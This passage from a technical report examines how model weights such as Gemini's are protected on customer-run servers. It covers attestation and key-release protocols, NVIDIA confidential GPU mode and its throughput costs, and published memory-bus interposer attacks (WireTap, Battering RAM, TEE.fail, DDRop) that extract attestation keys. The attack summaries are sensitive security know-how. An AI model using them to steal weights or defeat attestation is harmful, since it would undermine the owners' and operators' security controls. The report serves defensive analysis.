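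Google Cloud Dedicated would make the off switch harder to keep. According to 葉, its local operators can run the system for up to 12 months without any connection to Google and, in extreme cases, can refuse Google's updates. European governments want this independence because it prevents a foreign company or its government from shutting down their systems. Requiring a 30-minute heartbeat to Google would remove that protection. Google could let the local operator run the attestation service, but it would then be trusting the operator with the weights. An operator that can refuse updates can also refuse a security fix for the enclave. Google has not published how it will resolve these problems. The service's external key management does not solve them, because it lets customers hold the keys to their own data, not to Gemini.

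### Cirrascale's appliance

VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) gives the fullest account of Cirrascale's product, based on an interview with the company's chief executive, Dave Driggers. The product is a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing. It can run in Cirrascale's data centres or on the customer's premises. Each appliance serves one customer, who can pay by user, by token or at a flat rate.

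Driggers made several claims about how the appliance protects Gemini:

- The model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," he said.
- If someone violates the confidential computing protections, the machine switches itself off and sets a marker that keeps it out of use. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.
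- The appliance can run with no connection to the internet or to Google. It needs a connection only to load a new version of the model, and that can be a private one.
- For customers who can never connect the machine to an outside network, Cirrascale will take the old server away, erase it and deliver another with the new version.

Cirrascale (2026) confirmed in its press release that customers can use Gemini connected or air-gapped. The release does not mention volatile memory, the lockout or any other protection for the weights. Cirrascale's product page covers the privacy of customer data but not the protection of Google's secrets. The claims about the weights therefore rest on one interview with an executive who is selling the product.

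Some of what Driggers describes is hard to reconcile with Google's documents. The hardware resembles Google's certified server for the connected version, but that server shuts its model down after half an hour offline. Google's air-gapped version runs offline, but on hardware that Google supplies. Driggers said that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the appliance. The two accounts may be compatible, because a company can buy hardware that Google supplies. Shirodkar wrote in 2025 that customers could buy the NVIDIA systems for Gemini through Google or other channels. Neither Google nor Cirrascale has explained which version the appliance runs.

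The claim about volatile memory raises a larger difficulty. A server in a delivery van has no power, so a new version of Gemini cannot travel in its volatile memory. Either the server carries a stored copy, presumably encrypted, or someone loads the model over a connection on arrival, which the most cautious customers have ruled out. A power cut at an air-gapped site poses the same problem, because the model then has to be reloaded. The claim most plausibly means that only the *unencrypted* weights are held in volatile memory and that an encrypted copy is stored on disk.

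Google's connected server certainly has room for one. Six of its drives, with 92 terabytes in total, hold data for the confidential virtual machines, although Google Cloud does not state whether this includes the weights. There would be a practical reason to keep them there. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte. Over the minimum connection that Google requires, one gigabit per second, a download would take:

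8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

Without a copy on disk, every restart would cost the customer at least that long.

An encrypted copy of the weights on disk is not a weakness as long as the key is somewhere else. But an appliance that has to restart without contacting anyone needs the key on site, perhaps in a separate security chip or on another machine. Anyone trying to steal the weights would then find the encrypted copy and the key in the same building. How Cirrascale and Google handle this matters more than whether the model disappears when the power goes off, and neither company has made its approach public.

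Similar doubts apply to the lockout, which helps only against tampering that the machine can detect. Driggers did not specify what triggers it. VentureBeat goes further than he did, writing that even someone who physically has the hardware cannot get at the weights. If the appliance uses Intel processors, as Google's certified server does, this claim goes beyond what Intel promises, because Intel excludes physical attacks on memory from what its enclaves are meant to stop.

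Google's other partners describe the protection in equally general terms. Dell states that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. NVIDIA writes that its technology lets model owners guard against unauthorized access and tampering. Google says that confidential computing on both the Intel processors and the NVIDIA GPUs helps prevent tampering and leaks. These statements agree on the design, and there is no reason to doubt that the companies built it, but none cites an outside test of whether the weights are safe from the customer.

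*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security company CENSUS, examined whether attestation could cover Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs together in a related system, which ran on virtual machines in Google's own cloud. Because Google controls the building there, the evaluation cannot show how well an appliance would withstand attacks by its owner.

### What customers can personalize

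NVIDIA also says that confidential computing secures the data companies use to fine-tune Gemini, so that nobody can view or modify it. In another NVIDIA post, *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, Kumar repeats that prompts and fine-tuning data remain protected on Google Distributed Cloud.

It is doubtful that customers can fine-tune Gemini there. The Google Cloud overview, updated in July 2026, names two things customers can do with the connected version: send chat requests to the model and list the available models. In the original announcement, Shirodkar recommended retrieval, which adds relevant documents to each question, as a way of "eliminating the need for fine tuning". Google has continued with this approach. Lagonsin reports that a search service for the air-gapped version, in preview since October 2026, retrieves from the customer's text, audio and video and keeps the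 index on the premises.

Retrieval makes Google's task easier. The enclave does not need the extra memory that training takes, and every machine can run the same weights and approved software, which simplifies attestation. The customer gets less from it, because retrieval supplies facts but is weaker than training at teaching a model a new skill or style.

### Releasing the key to a customer's machine

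Google has not described in detail how the key to Gemini's weights reaches a customer's server. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, published a general procedure for this problem in September 2026. The procedure, called the Weight Custody Manifest, is an open standard with a specification, a software kit and a set of tests. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that, unlike earlier products, it "protects the model from the customer".

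The builder of the model encrypts the weights and signs a manifest, which sets out the conditions for decrypting them. The customer can hold the encrypted weights, but a key broker, a service that the customer does not control, holds the key. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. **Challenge.** The program in the customer's enclave asks the broker for a challenge, a value that is valid only once.
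2. **Evidence.** The processor produces attestation evidence, and so does the GPU if the manifest requires it. The evidence ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the running program and a transport key created for this launch.
3. **Checks.** The broker verifies the signatures and traces the certificates back to the chip maker. It also checks that nobody has revoked them, that the evidence is recent, and that everything matches the builder's conditions.
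4. **Sealed key.** If all the checks succeed, the broker encrypts the weight key so that only the attested program can open it. If anything fails to match, the broker sends nothing.
5. **Withdrawal.** If the conditions later change, the builder can withdraw the customer's access.

Each part of the evidence prevents one way of cheating. Without the challenge, the customer could record the evidence from an honest launch and present it again after changing the software. Without the fingerprint, a genuine enclave could be running a program that writes the weights to disk. The transport key stops the customer from reading the reply as it crosses the network. Without the GPU evidence, a protected processor could pass the weights to an unprotected GPU.

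The procedure involves two kinds of revocation. A chip maker revokes a certificate when it learns that a chip or a version of its firmware is no longer safe, and the broker then refuses keys to machines with that certificate. A builder withdraws a customer's access, perhaps because a contract has ended. In both cases the broker can refuse to release the key again, but it cannot remove the key from a machine that already has it, so the program in the enclave has to stop when its authorization runs out. The customer cannot remove that behaviour without changing the program's fingerprint. Google's heartbeat works this way: the machine stops if it no longer receives signals from Google. Neither kind of revocation protects weights that someone has already copied out.

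Software maintenance also becomes more complicated. Siddique, in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, notes that the decision to release a key is made before the model answers its first question but has to remain valid after software updates. Even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, so the builder has to approve the new version before the customer installs it, or the model will not start. The builder should also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, which may force a customer to update at an inconvenient time.

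A builder can run the broker itself or hire a company like OPAQUE, which it then has to trust with the key. Under NVIDIA's threat model for self-hosted machines, a supplier of confidential computing software should not have the keys to a production model unless the supplier has explicitly taken on the job of releasing them.

#### How OPAQUE tested the standard

The software passes all 91 public tests, which anyone can run. They are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. But the tests use synthetic evidence, signed by made-up certificate authorities instead of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary process, with a placeholder for the key. Pogorelec points out that passing the tests confirms that the code's logic works as written, and that a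 builder needs a separate test on the actual machine to confirm the hardware.

OPAQUE reports that it has also run the exchange on real chips, including an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which lets an outsider confirm that the program in use comes from the published source code. The runs on real chips show that the protocol works with genuine evidence, but they do not measure how it would fare against a hostile server owner, because the cloud operators had no wish to break it.

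OPAQUE acknowledges that an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce signatures as valid as the chip's own. The broker would check every certificate, find nothing wrong and release the weight key to a machine with no enclave. The chip maker can revoke the certificate once it learns of the theft, but a careful thief would try to hide it. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE refers to the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. Researchers have extracted such keys from current processors by physical means, as the section on memory-bus attacks describes.

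### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even if every signing key is safe, the model owner still has to know which machine it is connected to. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a common way to connect to an enclave. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Attested TLS adds the enclave's evidence to the connection so that the client, the person or program connecting, can check the software before sending secrets.

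Sardar and his colleagues found that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The client checks evidence from a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for the attacker's machine. Designers have tried to prevent this by cryptographically binding the evidence to the connection that carries it. The researchers tested seven ways of doing so, and none stopped the attack. According to SC Media, the underlying problem is that the protocol establishes which software is running but not where the server is.

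The weakness affects products in use. SC Media names Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. The associated vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. In response, SEAT, a working group on attested connections at the internet standards body IETF, is making formal verification part of its standards. Formal verification means checking mathematically that a protocol has the security its designers intended. Researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, have also questioned whether confidential computing can give European governments the digital independence they expect from it.

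The reported cases concern users' data, but a model owner delivering weights makes the same kind of decision, checking evidence from a remote enclave before sending it a secret. An owner who relied only on an attested TLS connection to protect the weights or their key in transit would depend on a guarantee that Sardar's team found to be missing. The damage would also be greater than when a user's connection is diverted and the prompts sent over it are lost. The owner cannot change the weights afterwards as a user would change a password, and a single diverted key could expose the whole model.

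The finding does not affect weights already inside an enclave, because the attack targets connections and does not read protected memory. It also does not matter where the encrypted weights are sent, as long as the key is not sent to the wrong place. The finding is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model this way.

It is not yet known whether the Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness. Its broker encrypts the weight key for a transport key named in the evidence, so the design does not rely on the connection alone. If the private half of the transport key never leaves the enclave, a diverted reply should be useless to whoever receives it. That is a good reason to expect the design to hold up better, but the seven failed bindings were also meant to tie evidence to a particular connection, and their designers presumably expected them to work. A model owner should want a formal analysis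 of the whole exchange before trusting it with a valuable model.

A server's location remains a problem even if the protocol is flawless. The attestation evidence shows only that an approved program is running on a genuine chip, so a model owner that approved a machine in one locked room cannot tell from the evidence whether the chip is there. If the chip is in a different building, under the control of someone with time and laboratory equipment, the owner has lost the physical security it was counting on. Google has some of the information it would need to recognize a particular server, because the customer supplies the service tag and the Intel access key in advance. Its installation documents do not specify whether Google compares these with the attestation evidence before it sends the model.

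### Similar hardware for the customer's secrets

Most confidential AI services use enclaves for the opposite purpose, to keep the customer's data from the provider. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted tier to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated copy of Cohere's model in a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors, connected to NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Prompts arrive encrypted, and only the customer can decrypt the answers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere charges nothing extra for this tier.

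With Cohere, the customer does the checking. Cohere has registered the expected fingerprints of its hardware and software with Intel's Trust Authority, a service that verifies attestation evidence, and every answer comes with an attestation report. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the model, so that outsiders can confirm it does not record or leak data. Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens once, when the machine starts, or for each request. A report that arrives with the answer is too late to protect the prompt, although it would warn the customer not to send another. Such a late warning would not help a model owner releasing a key, because one mistaken release is enough to lose the weights.

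Apple has a comparable arrangement with Google. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests from its customers, and in June 2026 Google announced that it was extending the system to its own cloud. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists the components as Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Google's Titan security chip and open-source host software that the two companies developed together. It gives the aim as meeting Apple's requirements for data protection and user privacy, and does not discuss protecting model weights.

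In Apple's case, Google owns the servers and uses enclaves to assure Apple that Google can't look inside. When Gemini runs on a customer's premises, Google needs that assurance itself. This changes who should verify the evidence before a key is released. Lugani and Narjala describe an option in Google's cloud that lets Intel do this instead of Google, because a customer who distrusts the host should not have to rely on the host's own check. With on-premises Gemini, the customer is the host and Google owns the model, so it makes sense for Google to do the verifying.

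Enclaves can protect Cohere's weights from a cloud company as a side effect, but this matters less to Cohere than to Google because Cohere's customers do not control the servers.

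## NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode and its cost

An enclave on a server's main processor (CPU) can hold a model's weights, but a CPU runs a large model slowly. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, inside an Intel TDX enclave without a GPU. The version with 14 billion weights produced 3.44 tokens per second, compared with 69.14 on an unprotected GPU. Most of this twentyfold gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the CPU produced only 7.13 tokens per second without the enclave.

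NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the enclave to the GPU. The company introduced it with its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips (including the B200 and B300). The GPU cannot form an enclave by itself. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), says the mode requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and recommends the SEV-SNP version for AMD.

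### How the weights reach the GPU

The main independent study of the design comes from IBM Research and Ohio State University. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how an H100 starts in confidential mode:

1. **Secure boot.** The GPU starts only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
2. **Session keys.** NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. They derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
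3. **Firewall.** The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the protected part of its memory.
4. **Attestation.** The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip. A program in the confidential virtual machine makes the usual checks of certificates and approved values. If the report passes, the virtual machine can put the GPU to work.

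The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU then fetches and decrypts them. Every transfer advances a counter that is part of the encryption, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host sends it again. The processor's own memory lacks this protection against replayed data.

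Once they arrive, the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind the firewall. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe GPU memory as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs its code and data unencrypted to work on them. Measurements by Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, fit the second account, since a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode.

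The GPU's memory is unencrypted, but its chips are sealed in the same package as the GPU, which makes them less exposed than a CPU's memory modules, which plug into sockets on the circuit board. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

### What outsiders could check

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design, but most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues therefore added monitoring to the open parts of the driver and intercepted calls from the closed parts. They also tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so the researchers asked it to explain why those 1,042 positions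 need to remain visible.

They identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Traffic | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Could see labels and queue positions, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands; the contents were encrypted |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Could infer something about transfer sizes from timing |
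| Reports of memory faults | Could see when the GPU logged a new fault |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Could see and alter some queue pointers; signatures should stop altered commands |
| Erasing memory | Could see the commands and alter the signal that the work is finished |
| CUDA, which carries weights and prompts | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The leaks Gu and colleagues found reveal what kind of work the GPU is doing and, in some cases, might let the host disrupt that work. They did not recover weights or prompts. They reported the leaks to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels and pointers as well as the contents.

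The last row matters most to a model owner because the weights pass through the closed driver of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The researchers saw the driver request suitable encryption keys, but could only infer how it used them.

Later performance tests fill part of this gap. Asad and Grunseid monitored the encryption library while a GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the virtual machine, and counted 8.44 GiB passing through decryption. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's encryption instructions, the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. Both results are good evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk data, but they cannot rule out leaks through the smaller signals that accompany it.

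NVIDIA's own sources differ on which part of the chip produces the attestation report. The chip's internal security processor can decrypt but not encrypt, which leaves its completion signals unprotected, and NVIDIA has not explained this limitation. Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 at a time, so their findings may not all apply to Blackwell.

### Why the GPU depends on the processor's enclave

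The model owner has no private connection to the GPU. The confidential virtual machine receives the key to the weights, decrypts them and passes them to the GPU. It also holds the session keys and controls the GPU's settings. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore take the weights without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that such a break-in effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, and they cite a series of published flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

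A valid GPU attestation report shows that the GPU is genuine, but the owner still needs the processor's evidence to know what software is controlling it. The section on memory-bus attacks describes how researchers used keys taken from a processor to defeat GPU attestation as well.

### Models spread over several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. On Hopper, confidential mode leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed. To compensate, NVIDIA assigns the whole group of GPUs to one virtual machine, so that no other customer shares the connections. This helps in a shared cloud but less on a customer's premises. Google's certified server for Gemini uses Hopper chips, so if Gemini runs across several of them, its partial results cross NVLink unencrypted, though the weights mostly stay in place.

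Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Eight B300s with 267 GiB of memory each have about 2.3 terabytes in total. A model of several terabytes would not fit unless the system moved weights in and out during use.

On B300 servers, the host also runs Fabric Manager, the software that decides which GPUs can communicate. Yin and Wang point out that the virtual machine cannot verify this software or the routes it sets up. Encryption should keep the traffic unreadable even if the host misdirects it, but the owner has to accept software that attestation does not cover.

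### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows computation inside the GPU. It slows data transfers between the CPU and GPU and, to a lesser extent, between GPUs. The overall slowdown therefore depends on how much computing the GPU does between transfers.

A model generates text in steps, adding one token to each conversation it is handling. During each step, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command on a single B200. They then tested Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Handling eight conversations at once, it needed about 185 commands per step:

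185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A normal step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the extra time made each step about 50% longer. Measured output fell correspondingly, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Larger batches reduce the percentage slowdown because the GPU does more work for roughly the same number of commands. Software can also record a sequence of commands and replay it with one instruction, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in an artificial test.

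Another delay comes when the processor collects the new tokens. Normally it prepares the next step while the tokens are copied in the background, but in confidential mode it waits for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait to a separate worker thread, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

Some reports of negligible slowdown depend on the choice of baseline. In *The Serialized Bridge*, turning off vLLM's background scheduling brought Qwen3.6-27B to 4,104 tokens per second in confidential mode. That is 1% below an unprotected server with the same setting, but 9% below the 4,522 that an unprotected server reached with its normal settings. The 9% figure is the relevant one for a provider deciding whether to adopt confidential mode.

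The bounce buffer causes much of the overhead. A standard called TDISP is set to replace it by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Both ends of the link need to support TDISP, and Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell when Linux gained its first TDISP support in February 2026. With TDISP, the GPU would still rely on the processor's enclave.

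### Measurements on whole models

Researchers first tested confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) cite a 2024 benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead. Wang, Waqas and Smith, from Mozilla's Anonym, also ran their own tests on an H100 rented in Google's cloud. In confidential mode, the first token took 22% to 28% longer to arrive, and the larger of the two models tested reached its maximum capacity with fewer simultaneous requests.

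For Blackwell, the most detailed published tests come from companies that work on confidential computing: Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil. Tinfoil's tests appear in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). These companies have reason to want small slowdowns, but all three also reported large ones. The table shows the share of throughput (tokens produced per second) that each system lost with confidential mode on.

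| Hardware | Model | Workload | Throughput lost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests at once, standard software | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 32 requests at once, adapted software | 1.2% (median) | Asad and Grunseid |
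| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens, adapted software | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | The same, but answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300 | Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests at once, prompts and answers of 128 tokens | 22.0% | Verma and Drean |
| One B300 | Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests at once, prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 | 11.0% | Verma and Drean |
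| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Continuous text generation | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |

Many of the figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The loss for GPT-OSS-120B is small partly because the server had idle time between requests. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the best of its own results. NVIDIA also ran its unprotected baseline without an option that speeds up communication between GPUs, so the gap may be wider on a fully tuned server.

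Longer prompts usually reduce the percentage loss, as with Gemma 4 31B, because they give the GPU more work per exchange. But the loss can grow with prompt length when GPUs split every layer of a model between them and have to combine their results after each one. Asad and Grunseid found that the loss for MiniMax-M2.7, split this way, rose from 9.0% with prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers they did not split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

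Larger models also tend to lose less. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured losses of 8% for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and 1% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. But the number of weights used for each token matters more than the total. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion, which may explain why it lost more than the smaller Mistral-7B.

Using fewer GPUs can reduce the overhead. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% on four B200s, about half as much as on eight, and the four delivered 94% of the output of eight. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per small exchange on Blackwell and almost as much on Hopper, which leaves NVLink unencrypted, so NVLink encryption is not the main cause of the delay.

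The relative slowdown is larger on faster chips because their calculations take less time, while the exchanges do not speed up to match. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that, with default settings, Qwen3.6-27B lost 11% of its throughput on an H200 and 21% on a B300. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance comparable to unencrypted models for the newer Rubin generation, but none of these benchmarks covers Rubin.

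### Loading models and adapters

Moving weights onto the GPU is much slower in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 55.48 GB per second on a B300 with the mode off and 11.26 GB per second with it on. At these rates, 100 GB of weights would take 1.8 seconds with the mode off and 8.9 seconds with it on. Inefficient loading software can add far more time. With confidential mode on in both tests, the standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, while a loader designed for the mode took 8.4 seconds, about 34 times faster.

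Loading time matters for a server that keeps changing models, but hardly at all for one that runs the same model all day. According to Wang and colleagues, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found slower model swapping and lower throughput in confidential mode.

None of the Blackwell benchmarks in the table measured a server that switches between many customers' adapters, but their transfer speeds allow an estimate of how long loading an adapter would take. Suppose an adapter corrects 320 matrices of the size used in the earlier LoRA example, at rank 16 and two bytes per number. It would occupy 168 MB, split into 640 pieces. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for pieces of about that size, copying them one by one would take 34 milliseconds. Yin and Wang found a much longer fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per copy, which would bring the total to 0.23 seconds. Sending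 the adapter as one block would take about 15 milliseconds.

A provider can avoid most of this delay by keeping popular adapters on the GPU. A hundred of them would occupy 17 GB of a B200's 183 GB. Only customers whose adapters were not already loaded would notice the delay.

### Fine-tuning

Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning on eight GPUs, with one run per setting:

| Model and hardware | Method | Throughput lost |
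|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% |

LoRA loses more because it reduces the GPU's work more than it reduces the coordination around each training step. Providers that personalize models with adapters therefore see a larger percentage slowdown, although LoRA still needs less compute overall.

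Asad and Grunseid got better results in general training on eight B200s, where steps took 11% to 13% longer. The slowdown reached 24% when they used a more compact number format, because the calculations became faster but the communication did not. They did not test training across several servers, which would be harder because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card and sends the data through the processor instead.

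### Added cost per million tokens

A loss of throughput raises the cost per token by a larger percentage than the loss itself. If a server loses a share L of its throughput, the cost per token rises by L ÷ (1 − L), because the owner pays the same hourly price for fewer tokens.

Wang and colleagues measured 993.80 tokens per second for Qwen3-30B-A3B without protection and 820.31 with it. Suppose the H100 costs $3 an hour in either mode:

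Without protection: 1,000,000 ÷ 993.80 = 1,006 seconds, or $0.84

With protection: 1,000,000 ÷ 820.31 = 1,219 seconds, or $1.02

Confidential mode adds about 18 cents per million tokens, or 21%. The percentage stays the same at any hourly price, as long as the provider keeps the server equally busy. By the same formula, a 3% throughput loss on a well-tuned Blackwell server adds 3.1% to the cost, while the 38.9% loss with standard software adds 64%. If the LoRA run on Llama 3.3 70B normally cost $100, it would cost $142 in confidential mode.

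## Attacks on the memory bus: TEE.fail and DDRop

A provider that uses confidential GPU mode still depends on the main processor's enclave, which stores most of its data in memory modules outside the chip. The data is encrypted when it travels over the memory bus, the wires between the processor and these modules. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and a memory module.

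Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded the encrypted traffic on the memory bus and learned secrets from it, first in WireTap and then in TEE.fail. A second group, centred on KU Leuven in Belgium, interfered with the memory itself, first in Battering RAM and then in DDRop.

| Attack | Systems and memory | Reported cost | Guarantee that failed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
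| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | About $1,000 | Confidentiality, against someone who can watch the ciphertext change | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under $50 | That each address leads to its own place in memory | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Confidentiality, as in WireTap | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
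| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | Freshness | Unencrypted memory of a TDX virtual machine, and a forged attestation report |

Neither group has reported stealing a model's weights. Their targets were keys, attestation reports and the memory of test machines.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

The first two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap's device read traffic on the memory bus without altering it. Because Intel's large-memory encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match repeated ciphertexts to known values and work out a machine's SGX attestation key. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts the cost of the equipment at roughly $1,000.

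KU Leuven reports that the Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros. When a server starts, its firmware checks that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM got around this check by creating such an overlap while the machine was running. Intel says this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

Intel does not plan to give either attack a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) because it considers both outside what its encryption is meant to protect against. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD responded similarly to a report from several of the Battering RAM researchers and announced no fixes.

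Newer servers appeared safer for a few weeks, until TEE.fail became public on 28 October. Six days earlier, Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, had written that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to Intel TDX. It added that the researchers had been unable to test TDX, because TDX servers use DDR5 and the researchers' devices supported only DDR4.

### TEE.fail

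TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A cloud company has both, as does a customer running a model in its own building.

Earlier estimates put the cost of monitoring a server's memory bus at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often argued that only well-equipped laboratories could do it. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 and say that computer hobbyists could do the same.

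As in WireTap, the weakness was repeated ciphertext. Intel notes that its encryption keeps data confidential only from someone who sees each ciphertext once, such as a thief who removes a memory module. If a program reads from a short list of possible values, and its choice depends on a secret key, anyone watching the bus can use the repetitions to work out which value it chose and so learn part of the key.

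On the Intel machines, the researchers recovered the key that certifies both SGX and TDX attestation reports, which undermined both kinds of report. The machines had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a platform with all current security updates, so a model owner who accepted only fully updated servers would have accepted them.

In response to earlier software-only attacks, AMD had recently added ciphertext hiding, a feature that stops a hostile hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature does not cover the wires outside the chip, and Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding available. The relevant OpenSSL code was written to avoid leaking secrets through timing, but that does not protect against someone who can see the ciphertext.

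Both chip makers replied on the day of publication. Intel wrote that the research did not change its position on physical attacks. AMD acknowledged in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the researchers had compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, and said it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

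#### Passing NVIDIA's attestation without an enclave

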